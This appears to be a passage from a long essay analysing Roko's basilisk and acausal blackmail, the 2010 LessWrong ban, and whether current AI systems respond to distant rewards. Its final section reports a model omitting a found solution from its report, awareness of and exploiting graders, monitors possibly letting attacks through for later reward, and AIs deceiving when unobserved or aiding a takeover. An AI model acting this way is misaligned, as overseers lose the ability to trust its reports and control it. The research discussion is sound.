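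It is unclear whether a superintelligence would reason as this second Bob does. The LessWrong user Tailcalled argued that an AI that began as a causal reasoner might change itself to keep acausal deals, but only deals that started after the change, so it would see no point in carrying out a threat that people had imagined years earlier. The 2026 post answers that this is true only if the AI judges a policy by what it causes. An AI that also counted acausal effects, and wanted to exist in as many worlds as possible, could find it useful to be the kind of AI that punishes people. Since nobody knows how a superintelligence will make decisions, Tailcalled's argument also lowers the probability without settling the question.

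According to the post, the AI could also save resources by punishing people in only a small, random share of the worlds where it exists. But if it punishes people in one world out of a thousand, they have only a thousandth as much to fear.

### Premise 4: people's choices depend on what it would really do

Even if Bob reasons timelessly, his best outcome is that Alice believes his threat and complies, whether or not he would have punished her. He has a reason to mean the threat only if she can tell whether he is bluffing. Alice can tell because she has his code, but people today don't have the code of the future AI in Roko's argument.

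In the refusal game, the threatener gains 4 if the target yields and loses 1 by punishing a target that refuses. A bluffer makes the same threat but never carries it out.

| Target | Chance of yielding to a real punisher | Chance of yielding to a bluffer | Punisher's average gain | Bluffer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person who is mostly unmoved | 10% | 10% | −0.5 | +0.4 |
| Person who is badly frightened | 90% | 90% | +3.5 | +3.6 |
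| AI that can read the threatener's code | 50% | 0% | +1.5 | 0 |

A person who can't tell an AI that would carry out its threat from one that is bluffing yields to both equally often. The bluffer does better because it doesn't spend resources on punishment. This is true however frightened the person is and however few resources the punishment would take. In Roko's story, the AI wouldn't even have to bluff, because people have already imagined the threat for themselves.

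This is the strongest of the replies. It works against any AI that punishes people in order to influence them, whatever its goals and decision theory. It assumes that humans can't model a superintelligence in enough detail for the blackmail to work, which is a safe assumption. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to set themselves up for this kind of blackmail even if they tried. *Worrying less about acausal extortion* suggests that simulating an AI well enough to make a specific deal with it would take something like a planet-sized brain, and that vaguely imagining a future AI is not enough.

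One reader of that post asked why the AI wouldn't punish people anyway, if doing so made them even slightly more likely to cooperate. But a person today has the same fears and has read the same arguments whether or not the AI eventually punishes anyone, so its choice doesn't affect whether she cooperates.

The 2026 post objects that a person doesn't need to understand the AI's whole mind. It claims that the AI's decision would depend only on a short argument, which humans can follow as well as the AI can. But the decision would also depend on the AI's rivals, its other uses for the resources and what it had learned by then. And the short argument is sound only if punishing people changes what they do, which is the point in dispute. The post itself concedes that expecting no punishment could be self-fulfilling, just as expecting punishment might be. If people conclude that the AI wouldn't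 punish them, they ignore it, and it gains nothing by punishing them.

### Premise 5: people who foresee the threat will give in

Yudkowsky's first response to Roko's post was furious, and he soon deleted the post. But in that response he also argued that people should make acausal trades that benefit both sides and ignore all acausal blackmail.

A decision theory can recommend acausal trade without recommending that agents give in to acausal blackmail. Two agents that know they reason alike will cooperate, because each does better by being the kind of agent that others cooperate with. The same reasoning recommends that a blackmailer's target refuse, because an agent known to give in attracts more blackmail.

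People who worry that they learned about refusing too late, after they had already thought about the threat, can still decide to ignore the basilisk. The functional reasoner that Yudkowsky and Soares describe likewise refuses to give in without having vowed in advance to refuse.

Even a reader who agrees with Schwarz that it can be right to pay a blackmailer has no reason to obey the basilisk, because nobody has blackmailed her and she has only heard a story about a blackmailer.

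The 2026 post also raises the concern that those who refuse to give in will suffer if enough others help build the AI. It compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, though both do better if neither betrays than if both do. In an earlier LessWrong discussion, a commenter answered a similar worry by saying that people would first have to agree to build an AI that carries out this threat, rather than one of the many that wouldn't. The commenter thought it would be hard to get them to agree on such a menacing goal.

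Refusing to help removes the motive of any AI that punishes people to get their help. It wouldn't stop an AI that tortured people out of spite, but that AI would not be extorting anyone, and there would be little reason to expect that helping to create it would keep a person safe.

### Premise 6: no other AI would punish the people who helped

The many-gods objection applies to the basilisk too. Interstice, another LessWrong user, pointed out that a person who helps one AI to exist may anger a different one. If only one AI can take over the Earth, making one candidate more likely makes the others less likely, so their demands conflict.

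Let *a* be the probability that helping would save a person from punishment, and *b* the probability that it would bring punishment on her. Let *L* be how bad the punishment is and *c* what she gives up by helping. Helping is the better choice only if

(*a* − *b*) × *L* > *c*

When *L* is enormous, almost everything depends on whether *a* is larger than *b*, as with Duncan's Christian-favoring and skeptic-favoring gods. The 2026 post grew out of its author's question on LessWrong. In the replies, the questioner gave two reasons to think that *a* is larger: an AI would probably rather exist than not, and Roko's version of the threat is the best known. But every rival AI would also rather exist, and a story's fame has very little to do with which AI humans end up building.

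The post suggests that the rival AIs might cooperate to threaten humans instead of competing. If they could agree on that, they could also agree not to extort anyone, and any AI that cared about humans would push for that. Yudkowsky suggested in 2010 that a friendly AI could also cancel out whatever an extortionist gained from its threats, making the threats pointless. One commenter thought an AI that rewards people who helped it was far more likely than one that punishes those who didn't, since people would take a promised reward more seriously than a threat.

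The many-gods reply undermines the assumption that helping is the cautious choice. It is not decisive by itself, because nobody can show that *a* and *b* are equal, and even a small difference would matter if *L* were large enough.

### "We cannot know"

The questioner had asked for one clear reason not to worry, and felt that most of the answers amounted to saying that nobody can know what a superintelligence would want. This was weak comfort, because ignorance doesn't make the probabilities cancel out. The questioner argued that nobody can predict a strong chess program's exact moves, but anyone can predict that it will usually value a queen above a pawn. A commenter replied that people understand chess well and have watched many games, but have no comparable theory or experience of acausal bargaining.

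That is a good reason to distrust confident predictions, but it doesn't show that the danger is zero. Another commenter guessed, without any data, that the threat had about a one in 10 billion chance of coming true, give or take a factor of a hundred. The questioner, who also had no data, thought that responding to the threat would probably change the chance of something significant happening by more than one in a thousand.

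The better answers don't require a precise estimate. The 2026 post argues that even a 0.1 percent chance of extreme torture would justify giving in, so a frightened person should help speed up AI. But the chance that a cruel AI will exist is different from the chance that obeying it will help, because obeying gives her no protection if the AI's decision to punish doesn't depend on whether she obeys. She would also add to the ordinary danger that people will build a misaligned AI before they know how to control it.

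Someone who obeyed every sufficiently frightening threat would be easy to exploit. In the thought experiment Pascal's mugging, a stranger offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion years of happy life in return for his wallet. If Pascal hands it over because the prize is so large, the next stranger only has to promise a larger one.

The post complains that LessWrong users agree that the basilisk fails but disagree about why. This is less worrying than it sounds, because the argument needs all six premises. People can reject different ones and still be right that it fails.

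A commenter on *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* suggested testing the idea without waiting for a superintelligence. Someone could try to write a program, at least in outline, for an agent that concludes it is vulnerable to acausal blackmail, and then check each step of its reasoning. For example, if the blackmailer is supposed to be in another possible world, the agent needs grounds for thinking that the other world exists and matters enough to influence what it does in its own.

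*(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* raises a different worry that doesn't involve blackmail. Suppose a person asks herself whether she should do all she can to create simulated observers who will ask themselves the same question and suffer if they answer no. She might already be one of them, so "yes" can look like the safe answer. But the observers exist only if someone answers yes. If the people who could create them reason as she does, and she answers no, there are no observers to suffer. If their creators reason differently, she has no good way to tell which answer they would punish.

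### When both sides are superintelligences

An AI that could read a rival's code would be in Alice's position. In the last row of the table, it yields to half of the rivals that would really punish and to none that are bluffing, so a rival making a threat does better if it is willing to carry it out.

Threateners could also know far more about an AI than about a person. Soares and Fallenstein describe a "retro blackmail" problem, in which a researcher has a copy of an AI's original source code. The AI can change itself before he decides whether to threaten it, but he decides by predicting what the original code would do. A human leaves only records such as messages and photographs.

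Yudkowsky asked why any human would put in the effort to give a blackmailer a reason to carry out the threat. A superintelligence might do the same work for other reasons, such as defending itself against rivals or trading with them, and unintentionally become a possible target. It could protect itself by refusing to give in, but two AIs that each committed too early could still end up in a conflict neither wanted.

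## Roko's basilisk: the ban, the publicity and the harm

Roko's 2010 post, "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick", offered a way to escape the punishment it described. A worried donor could buy a lottery ticket and resolve to give any winnings to AI research. If every possible outcome happens in some branch of history, one version of the donor would win and donate the money, which Roko thought would satisfy the AI. He added that someone at the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's research organization, already feared such a punishment enough to have nightmares about it.

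### The ban

Yudkowsky answered in the comments, partly in capital letters. He called Roko an idiot and told him not to think about superintelligent blackmailers in enough detail to give them a motive. He said he was banning the post so that it wouldn't cause nightmares or give distant superintelligences a reason to carry out their threats. Even at the time, he doubted that anyone foolish enough to give them such a reason knew enough to do it.

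He deleted the post and the whole discussion within four hours, according to *Roko's basilisk*, an article on RationalWiki, which is openly critical of LessWrong. He left a notice saying that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". He thought this was reason enough to remove it even if everything in it was false, "which is hopefully the case". He also warned that he would remove any further comments on the subject.

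Yudkowsky didn't ban Roko, but Roko soon left and deleted everything he had written on the site. When he came back briefly a few months later, he wrote that he wished he "had never learned about any of these ideas". He still put the risk at something like 1 in 500. He also wished he had never found the link that first got him thinking about superintelligent AI.

The moderators kept deleting comments, sometimes without telling the commenters. One user learned that a long comment was gone only by checking. Another threatened to make a global catastrophe slightly more likely every time LessWrong censored a post, by sending right-wing bloggers material that might lead to harmful regulation. Yudkowsky, who had just told everyone to ignore blackmail, didn't give in. The protester reported sending an email anyway, and hoped it had raised the risk by about 0.0001 percent. Other users doubted that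 an email to a blogger could do that much damage.

In the same discussion, Yudkowsky admitted that he had botched his attempt at censorship. He thought he should have asked Roko privately to take the post down, without any public explanation.

### How the story spread

The ban drew interest from people outside LessWrong. A few months after it began, an anonymous editor wrote on RationalWiki that LessWrong had an idea so horrible that Yudkowsky was censoring it to protect people's sanity, and that the members really believed this. The members couldn't discuss the subject on their own site, so they had little chance to reply. For several years, RationalWiki was the main source of information about the episode.

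The name also helped publicize the idea. Users called Roko's post "the Forbidden Post" until early 2011, when one of them coined "Roko's basilisk". Another had already compared Roko's idea to the "basilisk", an image that kills people who look at it, in David Langford's 1988 science fiction story "BLIT".

In July 2014, the online magazine Slate published David Auerbach's article "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time", which described LessWrong's users as "freaked out". Later that year, the webcomic xkcd mentioned the basilisk in a strip about keeping an AI in a box. LessWrong users discussed the strip in *Todays xkcd*. One warned that anyone who posted about the basilisk would be doomed to live in a universe where every other post was about it. Another suggested selling plush basilisks to raise money for Yudkowsky's institute, so that people would see the community laughing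 at itself.

Some users in that thread also complained that Yudkowsky was still making the same mistake. A few months earlier, he had removed people from a LessWrong Facebook group without warning, including several who had discussed the Slate article. He replied that he had been banning everyone he saw make more than one stupid comment, and that people mocking the basilisk were only some of them. One of those removed said he had spent months wondering what he had done wrong, and asked how to rejoin.

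By then the idea could not be kept quiet. LessWrong lifted the ban in October 2015, a little over five years after Yudkowsky imposed it, and published its own page explaining what had happened. The singer Grimes included a character called "Rococo Basilisk" in a 2015 music video. Elon Musk made the same pun in 2018 and contacted her about it, and the two began a relationship.

### What Yudkowsky and the members believed

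In 2014, Yudkowsky wrote that he had "very foolishly" yelled at Roko. He had been shocked that someone could think he had found an idea that would get people tortured and immediately post it on the internet. He said it had never occurred to him that Roko might be right about a benevolent AI. He worried that somebody might repair the argument, and he saw no reason to leave it up, since nobody gained anything by reading it.

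The record from 2010 mostly supports this account. Yudkowsky told people in his comment to ignore blackmail, and said in his deletion notice that he hoped the argument was false. But he also wrote that Roko had done something that potentially gave superintelligences more reason to do "extremely evil things". He complained that people could be clever enough to have "a genuinely dangerous thought" and not clever enough to keep quiet about it. He has since said that people who quote this phrase misinterpret him, but a reader could easily think he meant Roko's idea. He concedes that he should have made clear at the time that he didn't think Roko was right.

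The claim that LessWrong's members accepted the argument has much less support, since they generally rejected it at the time. Rob Bensinger, who defends the members in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, thinks outsiders came to believe this mainly because of the ban, although the ban shows only what one moderator feared. Gwern, a well-known user, wrote that only a few members seemed to take the basilisk very seriously.

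Some people probably did take the basilisk seriously. *Roko's basilisk* reports that commenters on the original post complained that merely reading it had made them more likely to be punished. One reply to Bensinger argues that critics are not entirely wrong, because many members thought a similar idea was plausible, even if they rejected Roko's version.

A 2016 survey of LessWrong's current and former users, as RationalWiki reports it, asked whether they had ever felt any anxiety about the basilisk.

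| Answer | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Had felt anxious about it | 142 | 8.8% |
| Had felt anxious, but only as someone who worries about everything | 189 | 11.8% |
| Had never felt anxious about it | 1,275 | 79.4% |

About one in five respondents had felt some anxiety, but they didn't necessarily believe the argument. People can be frightened by something they think is false, and the question covered even a moment's worry. The respondents also chose to take part, so they may not have been typical.

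Another common claim is that people used the basilisk to raise money for AI research. Bensinger says that the articles making this claim never name anyone who did so, and that later articles copied it from earlier ones. He also objects to treating a post on a community site as the view of its owner, because anyone with a few points from other users could post there. The July 2026 blog post *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* still does this when it calls the basilisk a "belief" and emphasizes that it comes from Yudkowsky's website.

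### The people it frightened

The ban made things worse for some of the people it was meant to protect. RationalWiki's editors say that they wrote their article because distressed LessWrong readers were emailing them for help with an idea they couldn't discuss on LessWrong. The discussions that moderators deleted were mostly counterarguments, so frightened readers lost access to the material most likely to reassure them. RationalWiki is a hostile source on most of this history, but its editors have direct knowledge of the emails they received.

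Open discussion hasn't ended the distress. A LessWrong moderator reports that about once a month a new user arrives worried about the basilisk or another form of acausal extortion. Other users explain why it doesn't work, and the new user then asks about a special case nobody has covered. The moderator thinks many of these people are caught in a loop where each attempt to settle the question gives them another reason to think about it. They can always wonder whether they have misunderstood an explanation, however good it is.

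Critch argues that distant agents can reason about each other without running simulations. The moderator recommends this argument to anxious people as a more productive way to think about the subject. One reader, who had been thinking about such threats for about ten months, found that it made the subject a bit scarier.

The moderator gives a brief refutation and then turns to practical advice:

- Find something else interesting to think about, or go outside for some air. Someone who struggles to exercise could start with a ten-minute walk.
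- Get enough sleep, eat properly and spend time with friends.
- Talk to a friend face to face or by video, since a text conversation is less reassuring.
- See a therapist, or ask a psychiatrist about anxiety or depression if the thoughts are persistent and intrusive.

The moderator guesses, based only on an impression, that anxiety or depression needing medical attention plays a part in more than 30 percent of cases that last over a month. The moderator also admits to never having watched anyone go from very worried to not worried. However, the moderator knows roughly 100 people who take acausal trade seriously and get on with their lives without fearing extortion, which may be more reassuring.

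A commenter objected that people in this state resent being told to move on, because it sounds as though nobody is taking their question seriously. RationalWiki's article answers the question more fully, listing everything that would have to be true for the basilisk to work. It adds that nobody has to obey a decision theory that gives terrible results, and advises readers to spend time with reasonable people and talk about something other than LessWrong's ideas. Advice to move on seems to suit people who have already read several refutations, since another is unlikely to help them, but someone who has just come across the argument needs to know why it fails.

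### LaSota and the Zizians

In 2025, the New York Times reported that Ziz LaSota, whose followers the press calls Zizians, had been preoccupied with the basilisk. The newspaper quoted her blog, where she wrote that she had come to believe a coalition of unfriendly AIs would torture her until the end of the universe if she kept trying to save the world.

This is almost the reverse of Roko's threat. His AI would punish people for doing too little to prevent human extinction, while the AIs she feared would punish her for trying to prevent disaster. Someone who took both threats seriously could expect torture whatever she did, so this version of the many-gods objection gives no comfort.

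The quotation is evidence of what LaSota once feared, but it doesn't show that other members of the group shared the fear, or that the fear was connected to the crimes some of them are accused of. The same article quoted Anna Salamon, the director of the Center for Applied Rationality, which has close ties to LessWrong. She had a broader explanation for the group's beliefs. She thought the idea that AI will either bring utopia or kill everybody already partly resembles the thinking of a doomsday cult. If she is right, people could develop similar fears without hearing of the basilisk.

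### Handling a frightening idea

Yudkowsky treated Roko's post as a possible information hazard, meaning knowledge that can do harm by spreading. By his own account, he did not need to decide whether the argument was sound, because reading it had no benefit. He was right that a bad argument can still hurt people, and it was reasonable to worry about the nightmares. But he was wrong to think that deleting the post would mean fewer people read it.

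Suppose 1,000 people will read a post if it stays up. A deletion that goes unnoticed prevents all of them from reading it, but one that causes a scandal brings in 100,000 readers instead. Deleting the post then reduces the expected number of readers only if the chance of a scandal is below 1 percent. If a scandal brought in only 10,000 readers, the threshold would be 10 percent. Yudkowsky deleted a thread that many people had already seen, just after insulting its author in capital letters, so a scandal was likely.

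The basilisk's publicity doesn't show that suppression usually fails because, as a commenter on Bensinger's post pointed out, nobody hears about the cases where it works. The commenter said that a Reddit forum had automatically removed every post about Tesla for more than a year before anyone noticed. Perhaps 99 frightening ideas out of 100 disappear quietly when a moderator talks to the author, and the basilisk is the exception. But secret deletion can create distrust. When LessWrong's users discovered that comments were vanishing, they began to wonder what else the moderators had removed.

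People also disagreed about whether Roko should have posted his argument. One commenter thought a forum about AI safety was the right place to publicly discuss a design flaw that could lead an AI to torture people, so that anyone building such an AI would know about it. Bensinger replied that if the basilisk was a real danger, talking about it put readers at risk, so Roko should have raised it privately first. If it wasn't, he said, the argument was bad and there was little need to discuss it.

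Bensinger's other suggestion is more useful. Roko's main complaint was that an AI trying to do the most good might commit atrocities along the way, and Bensinger suggested he could have said so in a sentence without telling readers they might be the victims. The commenter thought this left out acausal trade, which most people found harder to accept. Even so, Roko could have described the flaw using an imaginary agent and victim, as papers on decision theory usually do.

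The episode suggests that a moderator who sees a frightening post early should contact the author privately. Once many people have read the post, a short, calm refutation is better than a ban. The refutation should be easy to find but not advertised to people who have never heard of the idea. In a paper on information hazards, Bostrom similarly advises that it is often best to carry on as though there were no hazard. Frightened readers also need somewhere to ask for help, and LessWrong's ban took that away.

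One episode can't show how many people this policy would protect. Nobody knows how many would have been distressed if Yudkowsky had left the post alone, and the case is unusual because few frightening ideas involve a famous founder, an angry dispute and a memorable name. The policy also works only if the idea is an argument that someone can answer. A calm reply would not have protected anyone if Roko had posted working instructions for making a deadly virus.

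## Whether present AI systems respond to distant rewards and threats

Companies already train AIs by rewarding them, and some of those AIs may come to want the reward itself. Such an AI might also care about rewards from people other than its developers, including anyone who promises to simulate it later. Competing simulators could then influence a system much like today's, even though nobody has yet built an AI that could take over the world.

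During training, an AI attempts a task, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. *Fitness-Seekers*, a post by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes reward-seekers, AIs that have learned from this process to pursue the score. A reward-seeker usually cares only about the current episode, the set of actions that share one reward, so a promise of reward in ten years would not motivate it.

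The post mentions two speculative ways that a distant party could still influence an AI of this general kind. An AI that also cared about later rewards might expect a future AI to take over and reward AIs that had helped. Carlsmith, who writes about AI risk, has suggested that even a short-sighted AI might believe it was in a simulation run by an AI that had already taken over. The AI running the simulation would be rewarding its copies for working toward a takeover, so the reward could arrive within the current episode.

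A separate Redwood post from February 2026, *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?*, considers three parties who might promise to reward or simulate an AI later: human adversaries, a misaligned AI that has taken over, and the developers themselves. These parties may want incompatible things, so the many-gods objection applies to them too. Hostile simulators also have a plausible motive in Carlsmith's example, since a misaligned AI could want help taking over.

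Once an AI had taken over, though, it would no longer need its helpers and would have nothing to gain by rewarding them. Redwood discusses a similar problem, Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a stranded traveler promises to pay a driver for a lift but has nothing to gain by paying once he reaches town. In theory, training by reward favors causal reasoners, who wouldn't pay. But an AI in full control of its own reward system would give up almost nothing by rewarding its helpers, so even a slight inclination to do so might be enough. Developers who promise to reward good behavior would also give up very little by keeping their promise, so this consideration doesn't favor either side.

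Redwood Research is unsure how much to worry that an AI monitoring another AI would let an attack through in the hope of a later reward. The monitor might be too short-sighted to care about such a reward. Developers also have trouble making their own promises credible. For example, they could honestly offer an AI full control of its training in an isolated setting, to see whether it would do something undesirable, but the AI might suspect that they would interrupt it and train the behavior away.

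### An AI that always acts as if it is in training

Some reward-seekers might act as though they were in training no matter how strong the evidence that they weren't. Training could favor this behavior, because an AI that wrongly thought training was over might make less effort and score badly. Redwood adds that training may favor it only weakly.

For such an AI, the base-reality side of the simulation deterrence formula drops out. Suppose it thinks there is a 98.9 percent chance that nobody is training it, a 1 percent chance that its developers are, and a 0.1 percent chance that it is in a simulation run by an AI that has taken over. It ignores the first possibility, however probable. If it weighs the other two by their probabilities, the simulator has to offer more than ten times the developers' reward to change the AI's behavior.

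The developers may have a larger advantage than this. Redwood expects an AI with this habit to imagine the most likely way it could be in training, based on what it learned from past training. Its developers have rewarded it many times, but it has no experience of a distant simulator.

### Noticing a test

The closest observable behavior to an AI pleasing its simulators is a model acting with its testers in mind. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two configurations of one model, reports that the model often thinks about tests and grading without mentioning them. Researchers found this using a tool that translates the model's internal activity into short descriptions. These descriptions are sometimes made up, so the researchers don't treat them as a reliable record of the model's thoughts.

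In one case, someone tried to make Mythos 5 continue a harmful text they had started for it. The model continued briefly, then stopped and declined. Its output never mentioned a test, but the tool repeatedly described the model as suspecting one. Anthropic could not tell whether the suspicion contributed to the refusal.

In another case, the model found the finished solution in the project's history during a coding task. The task didn't forbid looking at it. The model used the solution and gave the user a report that didn't mention it. Its visible reasoning presented the choice as ordinary engineering, but the tool described reasoning that had to look like good practice rather than an attempt to match the grader.

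To measure how common this was, researchers had another Claude model judge the tool's descriptions at 50 random points in each of a set of coding transcripts from training. Most of the awareness they found was a passive belief that a grader existed. The model also sometimes considered how to exploit the grader, almost only in tasks that Anthropic had already classed as high-risk for such exploitation. A second method that doesn't use the tool gave broadly similar results. Awareness of graders increased during training and was lower in ordinary use. These measurements come from a different version of the model, and Anthropic warns that results for the final version could differ significantly.

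At least one current model considers who might be judging it and sometimes adjusts its work to suit them. But noticing a test is different from believing in remote simulators.

Tests often contain clues that they are tests. Suppose 5 percent of a model's conversations are tests, and it sees an oddity that is ten times as common in tests as elsewhere. The probability that it is in a test then rises to about 34 percent. A simulator who reproduces the model's ordinary situation exactly leaves no such clue, so nothing the model sees can change the probability that it is in such a simulation.

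Training has rewarded the model for giving testers what they want, so it can roughly predict their wishes. Distant simulators have given it no feedback, so it has to guess what they want, and the many-gods objection applies to that guess.

A model can learn to satisfy graders without any belief about who they are, because training reinforces whatever scores well, and that may include a habit of writing for a grader. To respond to a remote simulator, a model would have to infer that the simulator might exist and change its behavior for that reason. A model that recognizes tests can consider an unseen judge, but this is weak evidence that it would make a sacrifice for a judge it had only inferred.

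### How models reason about predictors and blackmail

Whether a model would respond to a distant party also depends on its decision theory. Most tests of this use variations on Newcomb's problem. Box A contains $1,000. Box B contains $1,000,000 if a predictor expected you to take only box B, and nothing if it expected you to take both. The predictor has already filled the boxes, so a causal reasoner takes both and is $1,000 better off whatever box B contains. An evidential reasoner takes only box B, because people who do so usually find the million. If the predictor is right with probability *q*, she expects more from box B alone when

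1,000,000*q* > 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − *q*)

This is true for any *q* above 50.05 percent. A functional reasoner also takes only box B if the prediction depends on the same decision function as her choice.

In 2024, Oesterheld, who first proposed surrogate goals, and several colleagues published a set of multiple-choice questions about problems like this. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, reports results on the set under the name DTBench. The set has 407 questions with correct answers, such as questions about what a given theory recommends, and 130 about what the model itself would do or favor. A second expert checked the answers to all 407, on which random guessing scores 40 percent.

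In the 2024 study, models that understood decision theory better also agreed more often with evidential decision theory. Anthropic found the same with its own recent models, and agreement also increased when a model had longer to think. Anthropic measures this partly because evidential reasoners might cooperate with their own copies without any contact, which could make it risky to use a model to monitor itself.

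Evidential and functional decision theory usually recommend the same choice on these questions, so Anthropic looked at 102 answers in which Mythos 5 had explicitly worked out what functional decision theory or a closely related theory would recommend.

| What Mythos 5 concluded | Answers | Chose the functional answer |
|---|---|---|
| Functional and evidential theories agree, causal theory differs | 90 | 90 |
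| Functional and causal theories agree, evidential theory differs | 12 | 10 |

Mythos 5 gave the answer that functional decision theory recommends in 100 of the 102 cases. A reasoner that always followed evidential decision theory would have given it in 90, and one that always followed causal decision theory in 12. However, Anthropic had no expert labels for what functional decision theory recommends, so the count relies on the model's own account of the theory. The count also leaves out every answer in which the model didn't consider the theory.

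One of the questions is the scandal problem that Soares and Fallenstein described, in which an honest predictor asks for money and paying is evidence that there is no scandal. Mythos 5 refused to pay, because paying doesn't affect whether the scandal is real. But it recognized the problem, named the paper it came from and worked out the expected answer. Anthropic says that awareness of being tested may have influenced the model's answer.

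This is poor evidence of how the model would respond to real extortion, because the predictor doesn't threaten anyone and a causal reasoner would refuse too. A case like the incriminating program, where a causal reasoner pays, would be a better test. If models lean toward functional decision theory, simulators would influence them more with offers than with threats. But a model can endorse a theory in an exam and act differently when it has something to lose. Anthropic also cites arguments that training by reward might push models toward causal reasoning.

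### Cooperating with a similar stranger

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that comes closer to acausal trade, because two models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma without communicating. The experimenters tell each model how similar the other player is to it, from 0 to 100 percent.

With typical payoffs, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Kundu and colleagues treat similarity as the probability *b* that if one player changes its choice, the other makes the same change. Starting from mutual defection, a player who switches to cooperation expects 2*b*, which is more than 1 when *b* is above one half. Starting from mutual cooperation, a player who switches to defection expects

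*b* × 1 + (1 − *b*) × 3 = 3 − 2*b*

which is less than 2 under the same condition. Above 50 percent similarity, two players who reason this way should therefore both cooperate. The experimenters tested nine models, ten times at each level of similarity.

| Model | When nobody mentions similarity | As the stated similarity rises |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Defects | Goes from never cooperating to always cooperating, which it first does at 60 to 80 percent |
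| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Defects | Cooperates 70 percent of the time at 80 percent similarity, then falls back to never |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Defects | Always defects |
| GPT-4o | Mixes both choices | Cooperates slightly more often |

The written reasoning of the models that cooperated suggests they did so mostly for selfish reasons. It often included the argument that a similar player would probably make the same choice, and hardly ever mentioned the good of both players. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player's choice as independent of its own, as a causal reasoner would, and defected even at 100 percent.

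The models were much worse at identifying whether the similarity score meant anything. In a later test of five of them, the experimenters told them that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Gemini and Claude cooperated anyway. Only DeepSeek and Gemma identified the score as noise, but when the score was 100 percent, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25 percent of the time and Gemma about 67 percent.

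Models also overestimated their similarity to each other when they judged it themselves. Their answers on a hard exam differed so much that a similarity score based on how often they agreed led them to defect almost every time, for an average payoff of 1.02. When each model instead read another's answers and reasoning and rated their similarity, the average payoff rose to 1.62. An AI that overestimated its similarity to distant superintelligences in this way might believe it had a trading partner when it had none.

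A distant agent would be harder to trade with than the other player in this experiment. The models received an explicit similarity score, while an AI thinking about remote simulators would have to estimate the similarity itself. Cooperation was also much harder in a game with more than two players, and an AI would have to consider many possible simulators. Kundu and colleagues warn that future models may examine such scores more critically.

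### Simulation Theology

If models don't believe in simulators of their own accord, developers could try to teach them to. Habdank (2026), in *A testable framework for AI alignment*, proposes this under the name Simulation Theology. He argues that AIs behave well while someone is watching and deceive people when nobody is, which he compares to psychopathy. He thinks a belief in a God who sees everything restrains some people with psychopathic traits, and wants to give AIs an equivalent belief. (For his claim about people with these traits, he cites a 2007 study of whether reminders of God improve behavior in an anonymous economic game, which is much weaker support than he suggests.)

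In the worldview he designs, an all-knowing "Higher-Level Optimizer" runs our universe to train humanity for work in base reality. Human lives are useful to it only if they are free and varied, so an AI that killed, enslaved or pacified people would ruin the training. The optimizer might then intervene or end the simulation, and the AI would cease to exist. The AI can't take humanity's place because the optimizer has no use for AIs.

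Habdank reports no experiments. He proposes to test the idea in four phases:

1. Fine-tune existing models on scenarios that use the worldview, and measure their honesty.
2. Look inside the models for signs that they have absorbed its concepts.
3. Add the worldview to the written principles that some developers use in training.
4. Include it in a model's initial training.

The proposal could work even on an AI that refuses to give in to threats. An optimizer that ended useless simulations to save computing power would do so even if this deterred nobody, so the shutdown would not count as a threat under the purpose test.

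The many-gods objection is much harder for Habdank's worldview to answer. The worldview requires the AI to believe that humanity is the purpose of the simulation, but also that it can't know the optimizer's objectives. Habdank needs this uncertainty to discourage the AI from exploiting the optimizer's goals. But an AI that is unsure what the optimizer wants has to consider that the simulation may have a different purpose, such as finding out which AI humans will build.

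Habdank supports the central role of humans by arguing that, since engineers train robots in simulations, a simulator might be training us. But the minds that engineers train this way are AIs, and an AI could more naturally conclude that it is the one in training and that humans are part of the simulated environment. Habdank rules this out by stipulating that AIs are incompatible with the optimizer's system. His main reason is that an AI might otherwise try to take humanity's place. This explains why the belief would be useful to humans, but it gives the AI no evidence that the belief is true.

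He also suggests that the AI could take humanity's survival so far as a sign that the optimizer protects humans. But anyone able to wonder about this must live in a world where humanity has survived. Miller and Turchin's indifferent simulator would also need humans to last until they built an AI.

An AI trained on this worldview might accept that it has simulators but reject the claim about what they want. It would then have to consider hostile simulators as well as friendly ones.

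Habdank acknowledges that an AI might only pretend to believe, or might reject the worldview in favor of a simpler one. Good results in the first phase wouldn't rule out either possibility, because a model could learn to give honest answers and mention the optimizer only because training rewarded it. His paper is also public, so an AI could read it and would then learn that people had designed the belief to control AIs, and that its training would have instilled the belief whether or not it was true.
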